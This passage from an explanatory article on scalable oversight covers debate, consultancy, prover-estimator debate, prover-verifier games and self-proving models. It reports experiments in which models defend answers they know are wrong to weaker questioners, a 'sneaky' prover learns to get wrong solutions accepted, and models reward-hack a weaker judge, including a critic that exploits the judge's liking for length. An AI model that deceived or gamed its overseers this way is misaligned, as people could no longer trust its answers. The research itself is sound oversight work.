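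| Questions | Answerer | Questioner | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | × 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | × 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 38% | × 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | × 2 |
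| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | × 0.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only eight false answers on GPQA Diamond, so its figure there is very uncertain. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted false answers at least as often as true ones, so its acceptance was no reason to believe an answer. It may have lacked the knowledge to question the parts that mattered.

In another test, Sonnet had instructions to defend answers it knew were wrong. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 such answers, and 18 of 198 when Sonnet also knew that its questioner was a smaller model. Haiku had accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes, 7 out of 47, probably because those questions were harder. The low rates are encouraging, but the test covered only two ways of deceiving a questioner, and a soundness guarantee has to cover all of them.

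### One adviser or two debaters

A person who doesn't know what to ask could have a second model argue against the first. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed this method, called debate, in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a judge hears from one adviser. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the adviser is told to argue for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest. The paper also describes a 2024 experiment in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. In other early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see.

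In this set-up, the adviser is equally likely to argue for either side, so the side it takes is no evidence about which is right. A judge who simply deferred to it would be right half the time, whereas deferring to a real adviser that was right 90% of the time would make the judge right 90% of the time. The experiments therefore test how well people can judge an argument when they can't learn anything from who is making it.

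Debate has done better in recent experiments with people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people's judgments of claims about COVID-19. Among people who began with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they heard a single adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, then chose again after the AI's arguments. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates. With a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough that it could be due to chance.

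The improvement after debate is partly due to the debate group's lower starting point, which was ten points behind. The group finished nine points ahead, but with only about 100 people per condition, that final difference alone could be chance. After a debate, people still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time. Combining several judges' votes and giving confident judges more weight produced the best results, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

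When AI models acted as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may give part of the reason. In its experiments on programming and logic problems, the adviser defended its own answer, and a critic could agree or disagree. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, lowering the judge's false-acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking once the critic had spoken. It summarised the critic's disagreement when it should have verified it.

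Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. If a critic points to an input that makes a program fail, the judge can run the program on that input, and it doesn't matter who suggested it. A judge who only counts the critic's disagreement as a vote has to know how reliable the critic is. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique worked about as well as several rounds of argument.

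### Flaws that neither side can find

A critic can help only by finding a flaw that the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses arguments in which both sides know there is a flaw but neither can locate it. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, and it has come up in real debate experiments.

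Suppose x is a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater, Alice, claims that it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, must pick one range to challenge, and she then divides that range into ten.

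Both debaters can tell that one of her ten claims is false by running the Miller–Rabin test on x. But to pick the right range each time, Bob would have to factorise x, and no known method can do that quickly. If he guesses, his chance of picking the right range every time is about one in 10³⁰⁰. A judge who could run the test herself wouldn't need the debate, but most questions have no such test.

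In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's claims instead of having to find the flaw. Here he can say that each range has a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice must then choose a range and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will usually choose a range that doesn't contain it, where his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. After another round, it will typically be off by one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw. She gains little from her original claim either, because Bob has already estimated that x is probably not prime.

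Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can secure a positive average reward in this protocol, whatever Bob does, under two assumptions. She must be able to answer every smaller question that her argument raises, and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ.

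Arguments that draw on many independent pieces of evidence tend to be stable. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this, ρ is 4. A chain of lemmas is much more fragile because one false lemma ruins it. If each of 100 lemmas has a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof could still be certain to fail, because it may be that exactly one lemma is always wrong. In that case ρ is 100. Splitting the proof in half at each stage lowers ρ to 2, but Alice's guaranteed reward shrinks with every extra stage. For a proof of about a million steps, it would be roughly one two-millionth, too small to be much use in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical steps to Lean and using debate for the rest.

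The theorem about a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on either assumption. Whatever her strategy, some version of Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her average reward roughly in proportion to how often her answers are right. Unstable arguments can therefore cause the protocol to reject a true claim, but they don't help Alice profit from false ones.

This result is about training, and it doesn't guarantee to someone reading a debate that the answer is correct. It shows that a good Bob exists, but developers still have to find him through training. It assumes that the human judgments at the end of the debate are correct. It also concerns averages over many questions, so even a successfully trained Alice may still answer a particular question wrongly without the debate revealing the error.

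An earlier version of the theorem was false because it defined stability badly. Three people who later became co-authors found the mistake and fixed it. The acknowledgements thank Lean for not accepting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier proofs.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that people find easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a "prover-verifier game" in which a small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking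 the sneaky prover's.

The same people, with the same limited time, thus checked solutions more or less accurately depending on which kind of prover wrote them. Someone who doesn't know which kind wrote a solution can't tell how reliable her own check is. She would need to know what the developers rewarded.

Developers can train something like the sneaky prover without meaning to. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. The judge's approval kept rising, but after a while the answers got worse because the model was learning to win approval for wrong ones. When the same model also learned to criticize its own solutions, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model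 that learned from the correct answers.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won nearly every time because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated mistakes. The judge's accuracy before training would have been a poor guide to its performance once another model had trained against it.

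The judge never changed during training, so a fixed judge wasn't enough to prevent this. Self-proving models avoid the problem by using a verifier that is sound against every prover, so no amount of training can raise a wrong answer's chance of acceptance above a small fixed limit. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, developed the idea with three colleagues. The model gives an answer and then has to convince the verifier that it is correct, using an interactive proof. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which studies verifiers that learn, notes that people design a self-proving model's verifier by hand. Training affects only how often the model proves its correct answers, which developers measure as an average over many questions.

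Suppose a self-proving model convinces its verifier on 90% of questions, and an ordinary model, with no verifier, is right on 99%. The ordinary model's user can't tell which answers are wrong, and the errors may all be of one kind. Gemma might describe most code correctly and still be wrong nearly every time about a function like the one Karvonen and colleagues studied. A programmer with a similar function should have little confidence in Gemma's description, however good its average is. With the self-proving model, she would get no proof for the 10% of questions where it failed, so she would know to look elsewhere.

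But to design such a verifier, someone must first specify exactly what counts as a correct answer. That is possible for a matrix product and often for a computer program, but usually not for medical advice or an argument in economics. On those questions, a person who can't check the whole argument has to rely partly on the model's record, so she needs to find out how well it has answered questions like hers.
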